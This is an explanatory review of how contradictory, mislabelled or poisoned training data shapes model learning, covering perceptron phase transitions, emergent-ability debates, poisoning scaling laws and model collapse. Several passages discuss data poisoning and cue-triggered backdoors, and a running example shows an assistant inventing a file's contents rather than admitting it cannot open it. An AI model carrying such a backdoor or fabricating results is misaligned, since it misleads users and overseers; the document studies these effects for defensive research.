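# How Inconsistent Training Data Affects Whether AI Models Learn Intended Behaviour

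## What inconsistent data, intended behaviour and a threshold mean

Inconsistent training data are examples that contradict one another, contradict the behaviour a developer wants, or have no right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that large text collections often contain many factual errors, and that models trained on them can repeat those errors. Developers would like to know how the damage grows with the share of bad examples. If it grows in proportion, cutting that share from 2% to 1% roughly halves the damage. If there is a threshold, the same cut might have no effect, or it might make the difference between a model that behaves as intended and one that doesn't. Statistical physicists, learning theorists and people who experiment on language models have all worked on versions of this question, but they use terms like "threshold" and "phase transition" in different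 senses.

### How models learn from examples

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text.

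Pretraining runs this procedure over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that web data supplied over 95% of the tokens for the open model OLMo 2, and Wikipedia less than 0.1%. Nobody can check that much text by hand. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset that developers have chosen, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a verifier (the program or model that decides whether an answer earns reward) scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A bad example in reinforcement learning is usually an attempt that received the wrong score.

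*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods for AI alignment, the effort to get a system to try to do what people want, work through the data. Developers choose examples and rely on training to find the rule behind them, rather than programming the behaviour directly. The intended behaviour is what they want the model to do on new inputs, and the examples don't fully specify it. Two networks can fit the same training set equally well but compute their answers differently and disagree on unfamiliar inputs. A good score on the training set is therefore little evidence of how a model will behave on new inputs. Theorists instead study generalisation error, the probability that the trained model is wrong on a new input.

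### Kinds of flaw

The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of training examples that contradict or fail to specify the intended behaviour. It is a convenient but crude measure, because very different datasets can have the same ε.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which concerns datasets that researchers compile from scientific papers, gives a scanning slip or a single mislabelled cell as an example of a random error. Such an error is unrelated to the errors in other papers, so when several sources report the same quantity, the correct values cluster together and the wrong one differs from them.

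Systematic errors repeat the same wrong answer. Every paper in a field might misread a unit in the same way, or a wrong value might be copied through a chain of citations. These errors can outnumber the correct values locally, even if they are rare in the dataset as a whole, and then no purely statistical check can tell them from the truth. Identifying them takes outside knowledge or a record of where each value came from. A similar problem occurs in language models. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that came with both right and wrong solutions. The larger models modestly favoured the right answer when the errors were random. When one false rule produced all the errors, they showed no such preference in all but one of the set-ups.

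Training data can be inconsistent even when nobody has made a mistake. Two careful annotators might read the same guideline differently, so one marks a blunt medical answer as helpful and the other marks it as reckless. Both labels look reasonable on their own, but they are contradictory examples, which give conflicting answers for the same kind of input. Proofreading can't fix them, because someone has to decide which behaviour is intended.

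An ill-posed example has no determinate right answer, such as a word problem with a missing premise or a programming task whose tests can only be passed by breaking its instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* discusses requests to decrypt a message that the model cannot feasibly decrypt, where "I don't know" is a valid reply. A training example that rewards a confident guess in such a case pushes the model towards guessing.

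Poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in the training data. Poisoned examples can look like honest mistakes, but an attacker chooses their content and tends to choose errors that agree with each other.

### Three things that can go wrong

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit when it cannot open a file, but some training examples show an assistant inventing the file's contents instead. The model might invent the contents every time, having never learned the intended behaviour. It might learn the behaviour weakly, admitting the failure in seven cases out of ten regardless of file type. Or it might admit the failure reliably except with spreadsheets, because the bad examples all happened to involve spreadsheets. An attacker can deliberately plant this last kind of exception as a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves only when a particular cue is present.

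An average score doesn't distinguish these cases. A score of seventy per cent could mean a weak habit everywhere or a firm habit with a large exception, and an exception covering one request in ten thousand would barely change the average. More good examples of every kind may strengthen a weak habit, but removing the exception requires knowing that it concerns spreadsheets. A study can therefore correctly report that bad data did little damage on average even though the model fully learned a rare exception.

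### Shapes of the curve

A dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology, plots a measured behaviour against the share or number of bad examples. The curve can slope gently, so that each extra percentage point of bad data changes the behaviour about as much as the last. It can be steep but smooth, with most of the change inside a narrow range, or it can jump straight from one level to another. A threshold, loosely, is an amount of bad data around which behaviour changes much faster than elsewhere, so both the steep curve and the jump have one.

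Physicists define a threshold more strictly. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) describes a phase transition as a change from one behaviour to another at a point of mathematical singularity. The order parameter is the quantity that tracks this change. In a magnet, it is the magnetisation, the degree to which the atomic spins line up. In learning, it is often the overlap between the rule the model has learned and the true rule. In the binary perceptron, a toy network whose weights can only be plus or minus one, this overlap jumps as the number of examples grows.

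No finite system can have a phase transition under this definition. Kadanoff argues this from the free energy of a finite magnet, which determines the magnet's other properties. The free energy comes from the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials. Such a sum is always positive and smooth, so its logarithm is also smooth, and none of the magnet's properties can jump. The magnet's flip from one direction to the other gets steeper as the number of atoms grows, but becomes a true jump only in the infinite limit.

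Real models and datasets are finite, so the useful test is to plot the dose-response curve at several sizes. If the steep part of the curve keeps narrowing as the system grows, the trend can fairly be called a "phase transition"; if its width stays the same, the change is a crossover. Few experimenters run this test, and machine-learning researchers use the term more freely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies it to any qualitative shift, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous.

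### Share, number and time

A threshold for bad data can be a share of the dataset or an absolute number of examples. Fifty bad examples make up 5% of a dataset of a thousand but only 0.005% of a dataset of a million. If the threshold is a share, the larger dataset is less dangerous, and a developer can reduce the danger by adding clean data. Adding clean data doesn't help if the threshold is an absolute number, and some poisoning research on language models suggests that the number is nearly constant regardless of dataset size.

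Gu and colleagues found a clear threshold in the share of useful, rather than bad, data. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall the facts. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. To test whether the lower shares simply gave too few repetitions, the team set the share at 20% and trained a 70-million-parameter model sixteen times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Recall stayed near zero. Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most; below some share, storing the biographies reduces the loss less than learning more of the web text does. Web text competes with the biographies for capacity but doesn't contradict them, so the result shows that thresholds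 in the share exist but leaves open whether contradictions produce them.

Training time is a third axis. The standard example is grokking, in which small networks learning modular arithmetic can fit their training examples early, answer new questions at close to chance for a long stretch, and then improve sharply with no change in the data. Barez and colleagues caution that numbers from this setting haven't been shown to carry over to large-scale pretraining. But performance can also swing sharply in large models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 a few sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, then a sum whose answer broke the pattern. The model got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although the training data came in random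 order throughout. Anyone comparing two datasets with one saved model from each could mistake such a swing for an effect of the data.

### Cliffs that come from the measurement

Suppose one question appears 101 times in the training data, and each copy independently has a 40% chance of carrying the same wrong answer. If about 60% of the copies turn out to be correct, a model that gives the right answer probability *p* has an average loss of about −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the frequencies in its data. If the model answers by sampling from its probabilities, it is right about 60% of the time. If it always outputs its most probable answer, it is right whenever most of the copies are correct, which is nearly always the case with 101 copies and a 40% error rate.

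| Chance that a copy is wrong | Right when sampling | Right when giving the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 98% |
| 45% | 55% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 45% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 2% |

Both columns describe the same model, but the middle column falls steadily while the right-hand column drops sharply. With 1,001 copies the drop is even steeper. The top answer is right 99.9% of the time when 45% of copies are wrong, and 0.1% of the time when 55% are. Copies play the same role here as atoms do in Kadanoff's magnet. Someone who only ever gets the top answer does see this sharp drop in accuracy.

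The threshold's position depends on whether the wrong answers agree. If 60% of the copies are wrong but split evenly among four different mistakes, each mistake makes up 15% of the copies and the correct answer makes up 40%, so the top answer is still correct. Krestnikov shows that this can make a model look better than it is, because a model that merely copies frequencies will win every comparison between the right answer and any single wrong one, without any preference for truth. In an 86-million-parameter model, the right solution beat one sampled wrong solution in 87% of cases, but it held only 59% of the probability when Krestnikov counted all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce.

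Scoring long tasks all-or-nothing produces a different kind of sharp drop. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and errors occur independently at each step, the success rate is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. As that accuracy falls from 99% to 95%, 90% and 80%, the success rate falls from about 90% to 60%, 35% and 11%. The drop is steepest near 100% accuracy, where each point lost per step lowers the success rate by nearly ten points, so the success rate has no initial plateau. Real errors tend to cluster, which softens the effect.

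### The dispute over emergent abilities

That second calculation was central to a debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness mostly came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, as in the ten-step task. The other gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability, as in the top-answer example.

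They then re-scored the same outputs. GPT-3 models seemed to learn arithmetic abruptly when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens. More test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. The team also produced "emergence" in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric. Their formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. They concede in a footnote that this is false, but the formula's predictions matched the data well enough.

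The argument has held up for some cases and not for others. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that scores on several hard exams and mathematics tests stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct choice, a continuous measure, showed the same pattern on the two exams they checked. Performance then climbed gradually rather than jumping. Later work has found real jumps within single training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of the correct next token stayed tiny, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. Copying the newly learned attention patterns (which govern what earlier text the model draws on) into the earlier checkpoint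 recovered most of the ability. Wen and colleagues also saw their swings in both the underlying probabilities and the scores.

Measurement can also hide sudden changes. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may learn many small skills abruptly but at different times, so that its total loss falls smoothly. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for grammar, in which overall loss fell smoothly while separate grammatical abilities improved at different checkpoints, both in accuracy and on a continuous measure. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and that it is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

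Where a threshold appears as a dataset's make-up changes can depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) scrambled the final layers of a half-billion-parameter model in 80 different random ways, then retrained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most versions scored near zero because they couldn't handle the format. Above 20%, all 80 performed at around the level of random guessing or better, so they had at least learned to give valid answers. At 10% they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at guessing level or above, and the split also appeared in the continuous loss. Someone who trained a single model at each share of exam questions could therefore have placed the threshold below 10% or above it, depending on chance. In related experiments on addition, individual runs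 jumped as model size increased, while the average over many runs rose fairly smoothly.

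## Statistical physics models of learning from flawed examples

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which side of a threshold a training run fell on depended on chance. Since the 1980s physicists have avoided that difficulty by studying networks simple enough to solve on paper, where they can calculate the position of a jump in learning and how wrong labels affect it. In several of these networks learning is abrupt, but the amount of data needed before the jump rises only gradually with the share of wrong labels. Later theorists, working mostly with linear regression, have asked how much a small share of bad data harms a model that already learns well. They find power laws and error floors, with no threshold in the share of bad data.

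### Teacher, student and overlap

Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes the usual set-up, in which one network, the teacher, defines the rule that a second network, the student, has to learn. Both are perceptrons, the simplest neural networks. A perceptron takes N inputs, each plus or minus one, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs the sign of the sum. The teacher labels randomly drawn inputs, and the student is trained on these examples without access to the teacher's weights. Training adjusts the student's weights to match as many labels as possible. The number of examples is αN, so α is the number of examples per weight. The student's generalisation error is the rate at which it disagrees with the teacher on new inputs.

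The weights of a perceptron define a plane that divides the space of inputs into two sides, one for each answer. Teacher and student give different answers only for inputs that lie between their two planes, so the error depends only on the angle between the planes. The cosine of that angle is the overlap R, and the generalisation error is arccos(R)/π. A student with R = 0 performs at chance. At R = 0.9 it errs on 14% of new inputs, at R = 0.99 on 4.5%, and at R = 1 it has learned the rule exactly.

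Kinzel cites a count by Ludwig Schläfli, which implies that a large perceptron with continuous weights can almost always fit completely random labels if there are fewer than two labels per weight. If 250 points in 200 dimensions are coloured black or white by coin flip, the chance that no plane separates the colours is about 4 in 10²³. A student perceptron with this few examples per weight makes no training errors, whatever share of the labels is wrong.

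To find the typical student, physicists weight every possible student by how well it fits the examples and add up the weights. The sum, Z, is called the partition function, and its logarithm determines the student's average overlap and error. Z depends on the particular examples drawn, so physicists average over datasets. Averaging Z is easy but can mislead, because a few unusual datasets with very large Z may dominate the average. The average of ln Z describes a typical dataset but is hard to compute. Sherrington's *Spin Glasses* explains how the replica method gets around this difficulty. The method uses the fact that ln Z is the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n approaches zero. When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the student trained on the same data, and its average is manageable. The theorist calculates this average for whole n, then takes n to zero in the resulting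 formula. That last step is unproven, so independent proofs of the results are useful.

### Why binary weights produce a jump

In the binary perceptron each weight is plus or minus one, so there are only 2^N possible students, and learning is complete once the examples have eliminated all but the teacher. The number of students with overlap R is about e^(N·S(R)), where the entropy S(R) is

S(R) = −½(1+R) ln[½(1+R)] − ½(1−R) ln[½(1−R)].

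The entropy is highest at R = 0, because most students have almost no overlap with the teacher, and it is zero at R = 1, where the only student is the teacher itself. Each example eliminates a student at overlap R with probability arccos(R)/π. The expected number of remaining students at that overlap is therefore e^(N·[S(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]).

The wrong students that take the most examples to eliminate have an overlap of about 0.7, where the bracket is 0.423 − 0.292α. The bracket changes sign at α = 1.448, a value Lyuu and Rivin established rigorously in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. Above this value, the expected number of wrong students that fit every example goes to zero as N grows, and below it the number grows exponentially. With a thousand weights, the expected number is around 10¹⁹ at 1.3 examples per weight and less than one in a million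 at 1.5.

This calculation averages the count over datasets, so it has the flaw that the replica method corrects. Between 1.245 and 1.448 examples per weight, a few atypical datasets leave so many wrong students that the average is huge, while a typical dataset leaves none. The true transition is at about 1.245. Below that value, according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the data, and above it only the teacher does. Gardner and Derrida, Györgyi, and Sompolinsky and colleagues used methods from physics to find the transition in 1989 and 1990. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* then proved rigorously that perfect learning occurs, though only at 2.08 examples per weight. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, built a general theory on the same ideas, in which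 learning curves can show phase transitions as well as power laws.

The student can't approach R = 1 gradually, because almost-correct students fit the data badly. A student with a single wrong weight disagrees with the teacher on about 2α√N/π training examples. With 10,000 weights and α = 1.3, that one weight causes about 83 mistakes. No students close to the teacher also fit the data. Just below the transition, a student that does fit is usually far from the teacher.

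Kinzel works through a version with noisy training that needs no replicas, following Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992). Here the student's weights keep flipping at random, and a parameter β sets how strongly training favours flips that reduce mistakes. When β is very small and the examples correspondingly many, the student settles at whichever overlap gives the lowest value of

βα·arccos(R)/π − S(R).

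The first term, the energy, penalises mistakes, and the second favours overlaps that many students share. Perfect learning always scores zero. When βα is below 1.69, some imperfect overlap scores lower because so many students share it. At 1.69 the two scores are equal, and the student jumps from an overlap of about 0.6, with an error of about 30%, to zero error.

The imperfect state remains a local minimum until βα = 2.08, so training by small random changes can get stuck in it even though a perfect solution exists. Such a learner needs up to 23% more data than one that could search every possible student. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) reports a similar trap for intermediate amounts of data. A practical training method may therefore need considerably more data to find a rule than is needed to determine it.

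With continuous weights, the jump disappears because there are always students closer to the teacher, and moving towards them only slightly reduces the volume of available students. At a small angle θ, the logarithm of that volume is about N ln θ, and the penalty from the examples is about αNθ/π. The difference is greatest at θ = π/α, where the error is 1/α. A more careful average changes the constant, but the error remains proportional to 1/α, so doubling the data halves it. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* gives the same inverse law for layered networks whose training error varies smoothly with their weights.

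### Learning nothing, and forgetting everything

The parity machine is an extreme case of delayed learning. It consists of several perceptrons, each receiving a separate part of the input, and its output is the product of their signs. With three perceptrons, knowing two of the signs gives no information about the output if the third is unknown. A student whose perceptrons each have overlap R with the teacher's agrees with the teacher on a fraction ½[1 + (1 − 2 arccos(R)/π)³] of inputs, or 50.01% at R = 0.1. For small R, the gain in agreement grows as R³, while the loss of entropy grows as R². A slight improvement therefore never offsets the entropy it loses, and the student stays at chance.

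If the weights are binary, about 2^N students have zero overlap with the teacher. Each example eliminates half of them, so none remain after N examples. By the same counting argument as before, students with intermediate overlap never dominate, so at α = 1 the student jumps from chance performance to perfect learning. Just before that, it can fit every training label and still do no better than chance on new inputs.

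Kinzel also describes an abrupt failure in attractor networks. These networks store patterns, such as the pixels of a letter, in the connections between N units, and can restore a damaged copy of a pattern to the original. Each additional pattern adds noise to the recall of the others. Recall is good up to about 0.14N patterns, but beyond that the network settles into states that have nothing in common with the stored patterns. This happens even though no single pattern is wrong, because all the patterns are stored in the same connections. This too is a threshold in load, the number of patterns per unit.

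### What flipped labels do to the jump

If each of the teacher's labels is flipped with probability η, independently of everything else, then η is the contamination fraction. A student whose true error is *e* disagrees with the flawed labels on a share η + (1 − 2η)*e* of the examples. The first term is the same for every student, so it doesn't affect which student fits the labels best. The flips only shrink the differences between students by the factor 1 − 2η, which weakens the data's influence on which student is selected.

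In the noisy-training model, the jump therefore moves from 1.69 to 1.69/(1 − 2η), where η is the fraction of labels flipped. This gives 1.88 when 5% of labels are flipped, 2.11 at 10% and 2.82 at 20%. At the jump, error still falls from about 30% to zero, so the student learns the rule perfectly even when a fifth of its training labels are wrong.

In a small network, flipped labels also blur the jump. With 100 weights, two examples per weight and 20% flipped labels, a student with one wrong weight differs from the teacher on only about 13 examples. If half of those have flipped labels, the student and teacher fit the data equally well. On average, one or two of the hundred such students will fit the data at least as well as the teacher. With 10,000 weights, the expected number of such students is less than one ten-millionth. Such flips therefore soften the transition at finite size but do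 not turn it into a crossover in the strict sense.

Flipped labels also create conflicts that no student can resolve. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* finds that a perceptron can fit a partly corrupted training set without error only up to a value of α that depends on the noise. With a larger dataset, any student must get some training examples wrong. Physicists would call such a dataset frustrated, the term Sherrington uses for magnets whose atoms are subject to incompatible interactions. Near the limit, a student picked at random from those that still fit the data generalises better than the one that fits with the widest margin, although the widest-margin student does better when data are scarce.

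### A counting bound

A simple argument shows how much data any learner needs, whatever its training method. Identifying a teacher with N binary weights takes N bits of information. A correct yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. If the label has a probability η of being flipped, it supplies at most 1 − H(η) bits, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether a flip has happened. Since αN labels must supply N bits,

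α ≥ 1/(1 − H(η)).

| Labels flipped | Most information per label (bits) | Fewest examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.88 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.60 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.42 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34.4 |

With clean labels, the binary parity machine meets this bound exactly, needing one example per weight. The binary perceptron needs 1.245 because its later labels are partly predictable from earlier ones and so provide less than one bit of information each.

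The number of examples required per weight rises smoothly across the table and becomes infinite only at 50% flipped labels, where the labels carry no information. A learner with a fixed dataset can still fail abruptly. For example, a learner that meets the bound exactly and has 1.9 examples per weight succeeds at 10% flipped labels, where it needs 1.88, but fails at 10.5%, where it needs 1.94. With four examples per weight, the same learner would tolerate up to about 21%. A small rise in label noise therefore causes failure only when the learner had barely enough data to begin with.

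The bound assumes that labels are flipped independently. If the errors are systematic, some of the information in the labels describes the wrong rule, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

### Rules the student cannot represent

In the examples so far, some student can match the teacher exactly. Physicists call a rule unrealisable if no student can. *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feedforward Neural Networks* studies a student that receives only some of the teacher's inputs. Many examples are then ambiguous to the student, because identical visible inputs can have opposite labels depending on the hidden ones. The paper shows that hiding inputs in this way is equivalent to adding noise to the inputs or the weights. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) describes a related set-up in which noise corrupts the inputs before the teacher labels them. Such noise mostly changes the labels of borderline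 cases, whereas random label flips affect easy and hard cases alike.

That difference affects the jump. If the student sees a share γ of the teacher's inputs, its error is arccos(√γ·R)/π, which never reaches zero. With this error in the noisy-training formula, the last few weights make little difference to the number of mistakes near R = 1, so entropy keeps the student slightly imperfect. If γ is above about 0.93, there is still a jump, but it leads to a good student rather than a perfect one. Below 0.93, the jump vanishes and the error falls smoothly as data accumulate. At γ = 0.93, even the best possible student errs on about 8% of inputs.

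Seung and colleagues also found that, for unrealisable rules, noisier training can sometimes lower generalisation error, so fitting the examples as closely as possible isn't always best. They found too that such rules may have many imperfect solutions of nearly equal quality, separated by high barriers, so the one the student reaches depends on where training began. This would resemble the run-to-run variation that Zhao and colleagues observed, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

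These results give developers some reason to distinguish careless labels from underspecified ones. In the models, learning still succeeds suddenly when labels are careless, but it happens later. Underspecified labels can remove the sudden improvement and leave a permanent error.

### Gradual damage and the analyticity barrier

A developer with plenty of data is more likely to ask how much worse a working model gets as bad examples accumulate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, begin with a result they call the analyticity barrier. A model that estimates a single number illustrates it. A fraction ε of the training examples are bad and have the value 1, the clean examples have the value 0, and training minimises the average squared error. The best estimate is the mean, ε, so the squared error on clean data is ε². This is 0.01 with 10% bad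 data and 0.0001 with 1%.

The same two steps apply whenever the loss is a smooth (strictly, analytic) function with a well-defined minimum on clean data. First, a small share ε of bad examples shifts the learned parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Second, the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, so a small shift raises it only in proportion to the square of the shift. The increase in clean loss is therefore proportional to ε², unless the bad examples happen not to shift the parameters at all. The theorem permits only whole-number powers of ε.

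The quadratic scaling in ε applies to small ε, near one minimum. A jump could still occur at some larger ε, where a different minimum becomes the lowest. The scaling also doesn't cover binary weights, which can't shift by a small amount, or a model that stops training early. That model isn't at the minimum, so the slope isn't zero and a shift has an effect proportional to ε.

Halder and colleagues had a reason to look for exceptions, because the damage in their language models followed a fractional power of ε. They show how heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples are extremely large, can produce a fractional power. A learner may limit the influence of any single example by clipping it at some size τ. If τ is low, clipping discards genuine information from the rare large examples, causing an error that shrinks as τ^(−b). Raising τ also gives bad examples more influence, which grows as ετ^g.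 The best compromise is to set τ proportional to ε^(−1/(b+g)), which makes the damage proportional to ε^(2b/(b+g)). The exponent is 1 if b and g are equal, and it returns to 2 only if the tail is so thin that clipping causes almost no error.

To check this, they solved a model exactly. The model has P parameters and D examples, and each example concerns only one parameter. The probability that a clean example exceeds size *t* is t^(−q). The exponent turns out to depend on the order in which two limits are taken.

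If the number of examples per parameter stays fixed while ε shrinks, a typical parameter has only a handful of clean examples, so one bad example is enough to spoil it. Lowering ε reduces the number of spoiled parameters but leaves each of them as badly spoiled as before, and the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If the number of examples per parameter grows without limit before ε shrinks, every parameter has many clean examples that dilute its few bad ones, and the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Simulations by Halder and colleagues matched both exponents and showed a smooth transition between them as the amount of data per parameter changed.

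The exponent determines how much cleaning is worth:

| Exponent | Damage left after halving ε | Cut in ε needed for a tenfold cut in damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 3.2-fold |
| 1.5 | 35% | 4.6-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 71% | 100-fold |

With an exponent of 2, halving the bad data removes three quarters of the harm, and the last traces hardly matter. With an exponent of 0.5, halving it removes only 29%. Harm then rises most steeply near zero contamination, so 0.1% contamination does about a third as much harm as 1%. Someone who compared only a clean dataset with a slightly dirty one might mistake this steep rise for a threshold.

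### The pretraining runs

Halder and colleagues trained language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 9 to 40 billion tokens of web text. They inserted artificial conversations into some copies of the text. In these, the user's message contained an unusual character ten times, and the assistant replied with random characters or, in a second set of runs, with French translations of English documents. The researchers compared the models' perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on clean text with that of a matching model trained without the insertions.

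Perplexity rose with the share of bad tokens over the whole range tested, roughly as a power law. The fitted exponent was not a whole number. It began near 1, then fell during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training budgets, bigger models had both a higher exponent and a higher overall level in the fitted law.

These runs are good evidence that bad data can damage general performance without a threshold, at least over the shares tested, but weaker evidence that heavy tails are the explanation. Halder and colleagues have to assume that the loss is close to quadratic late in training, that the flattest directions of the loss have a heavy-tailed distribution, and that their runs stopped near the time when two competing effects balance. They measured the distribution in only one model, with 168 million parameters, and part of that measurement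 is numerically unreliable. Another possible explanation is that incomplete training alone produced a sum of a term in ε and a term in ε², which looks like a power between 1 and 2 over a narrow range of ε. Halder and colleagues consider the linear term and argue that it can't account for the larger models, but testing a wider range of ε would give a clearer answer.

The unusual character also matters because it marks every bad example and could serve as the cue for a backdoor. The bad examples therefore take up training and capacity without directly contradicting the clean text. A model trained on contradictory examples without such a marker might follow a different curve.

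### An error floor that more data does not lower

Adding clean data is a natural remedy, but it often brings more bad data with it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens if the dataset grows while the bad share stays fixed. Their subject is synthetic data, meaning data that another model generated, but their definition takes in any examples whose distribution differs from the real one. For linear regression with *d* parameters and *n* examples, and with many more examples than parameters, they find

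test error ≈ σ²d/n + ε²c².

Here σ² is the random noise in the labels and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels departs from the true rule. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, and they warn that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause it.

The warning is correct, but "collapse" here means only that error stops falling, which may happen when it is already very low. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% produces a floor of 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall to that level until there are 10,000 examples per parameter. At a share of 10%, the floor is 0.01, which matters from about 100 examples per parameter. Because the floor is proportional to ε², halving the synthetic share cuts it to a quarter.

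The formula also separates random errors from systematic ones. Purely random mistakes in the synthetic labels are included in σ², and their effect averages out with enough data. Only a consistent departure from the true rule contributes to c².

The benefit of removing the last few bad examples depends on how much good data there is. Dohmatob and colleagues give a fuller formula for a plain least-squares fit, in which the damage from the synthetic examples is c²[ε² + ε(1 − ε)φ/(1 − φ)], where φ = d/n is the number of parameters per example. With a thousand examples per parameter, lowering ε from 1% to 0.5% leaves 27% of that damage, close to the quarter that a pure square law would give. With ten examples per parameter it leaves 48%, because the term proportional to ε dominates. Halder and colleagues similarly caution that they expect their own law for plentiful data to hold only when ε is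 larger than roughly the number of parameters per example.

Dohmatob and colleagues then ran experiments beyond linear regression. In small networks trained on images of handwritten digits, the error levelled off unless the synthetic share was close to zero. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple children's stories mixed with stories written by a similar model. The synthetic stories slowed the improvement, and the team expects an eventual plateau but did not observe one. In their theory, giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the error floor unless the weight goes to zero as the dataset grows.

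Later work has narrowed the claim. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on synthetic text need not harm large language models. Rephrased web text mixed with natural text helped, while newly generated textbook-style material often raised the loss, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. This is roughly what the formula predicts if rephrasing keeps c² small, though the formula doesn't explain why rephrased text would help rather than have no effect.

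Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, show that changing the order of training examples can remove the error floor. They study stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters one example at a time and is closer to how people train real networks. When real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, a floor proportional to ε² remains. When all the synthetic examples come first, the later real examples gradually erase their influence, and the error can fall towards zero. The synthetic data then only provide a starting point, which may be better or worse than starting from nothing. Both procedures can use the same two kinds of data in the same proportions, so ε alone can't predict the result. Putting the synthetic examples first requires knowing which ones they are, and a developer who knew which labels were wrong could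 simply delete them.

### What the models leave out

A perceptron learns a single rule, and its overlap with the intended rule measures how well it has learned. A language model can often tell from the context which kind of example it is dealing with, and may learn the good behaviour in some contexts and the bad one in others. For example, an assistant might admit that it couldn't open a file, except when the file is a spreadsheet. The perceptron calculations don't capture this, because they assign wrong labels to random inputs, and a perceptron couldn't learn the wrong labels as a separate exception anyway.

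The students also start from nothing, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, probably including something close to the intended behaviour. A developer might adjust billions of parameters with a few thousand examples, or around a millionth of an example per parameter. That ratio would be far too low for the binary perceptron, yet fine-tuning works. The parameter count is evidently the wrong measure of how much the model still has to learn, and nobody knows the right one. Developers therefore can't use the value 1.245 or the table of flipped labels to work out how close a particular model is to a threshold, even if it has one.

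In these models, nobody chooses the errors to do harm either. An adversary who can see the data would put wrong labels where they matter most, and learning theorists handle that case with worst-case bounds. Theorists can also calculate R in these models because they know the teacher's weights. No such list of weights defines a language model's intended behaviour, so experimenters have to find a measurable substitute for R before they can check whether it jumps.

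## Learning theory and the share of corrupted data a learner can tolerate

Physicists calculate what happens to a typical student on typical data, whereas learning theorists want guarantees that hold for every rule in some family and every distribution of inputs. The share of corrupted data that these guarantees allow depends mostly on what produces the errors. The limit is 50% if errors occur independently at random, but it may be 1% or lower if an adversary chooses them.

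### Random flips

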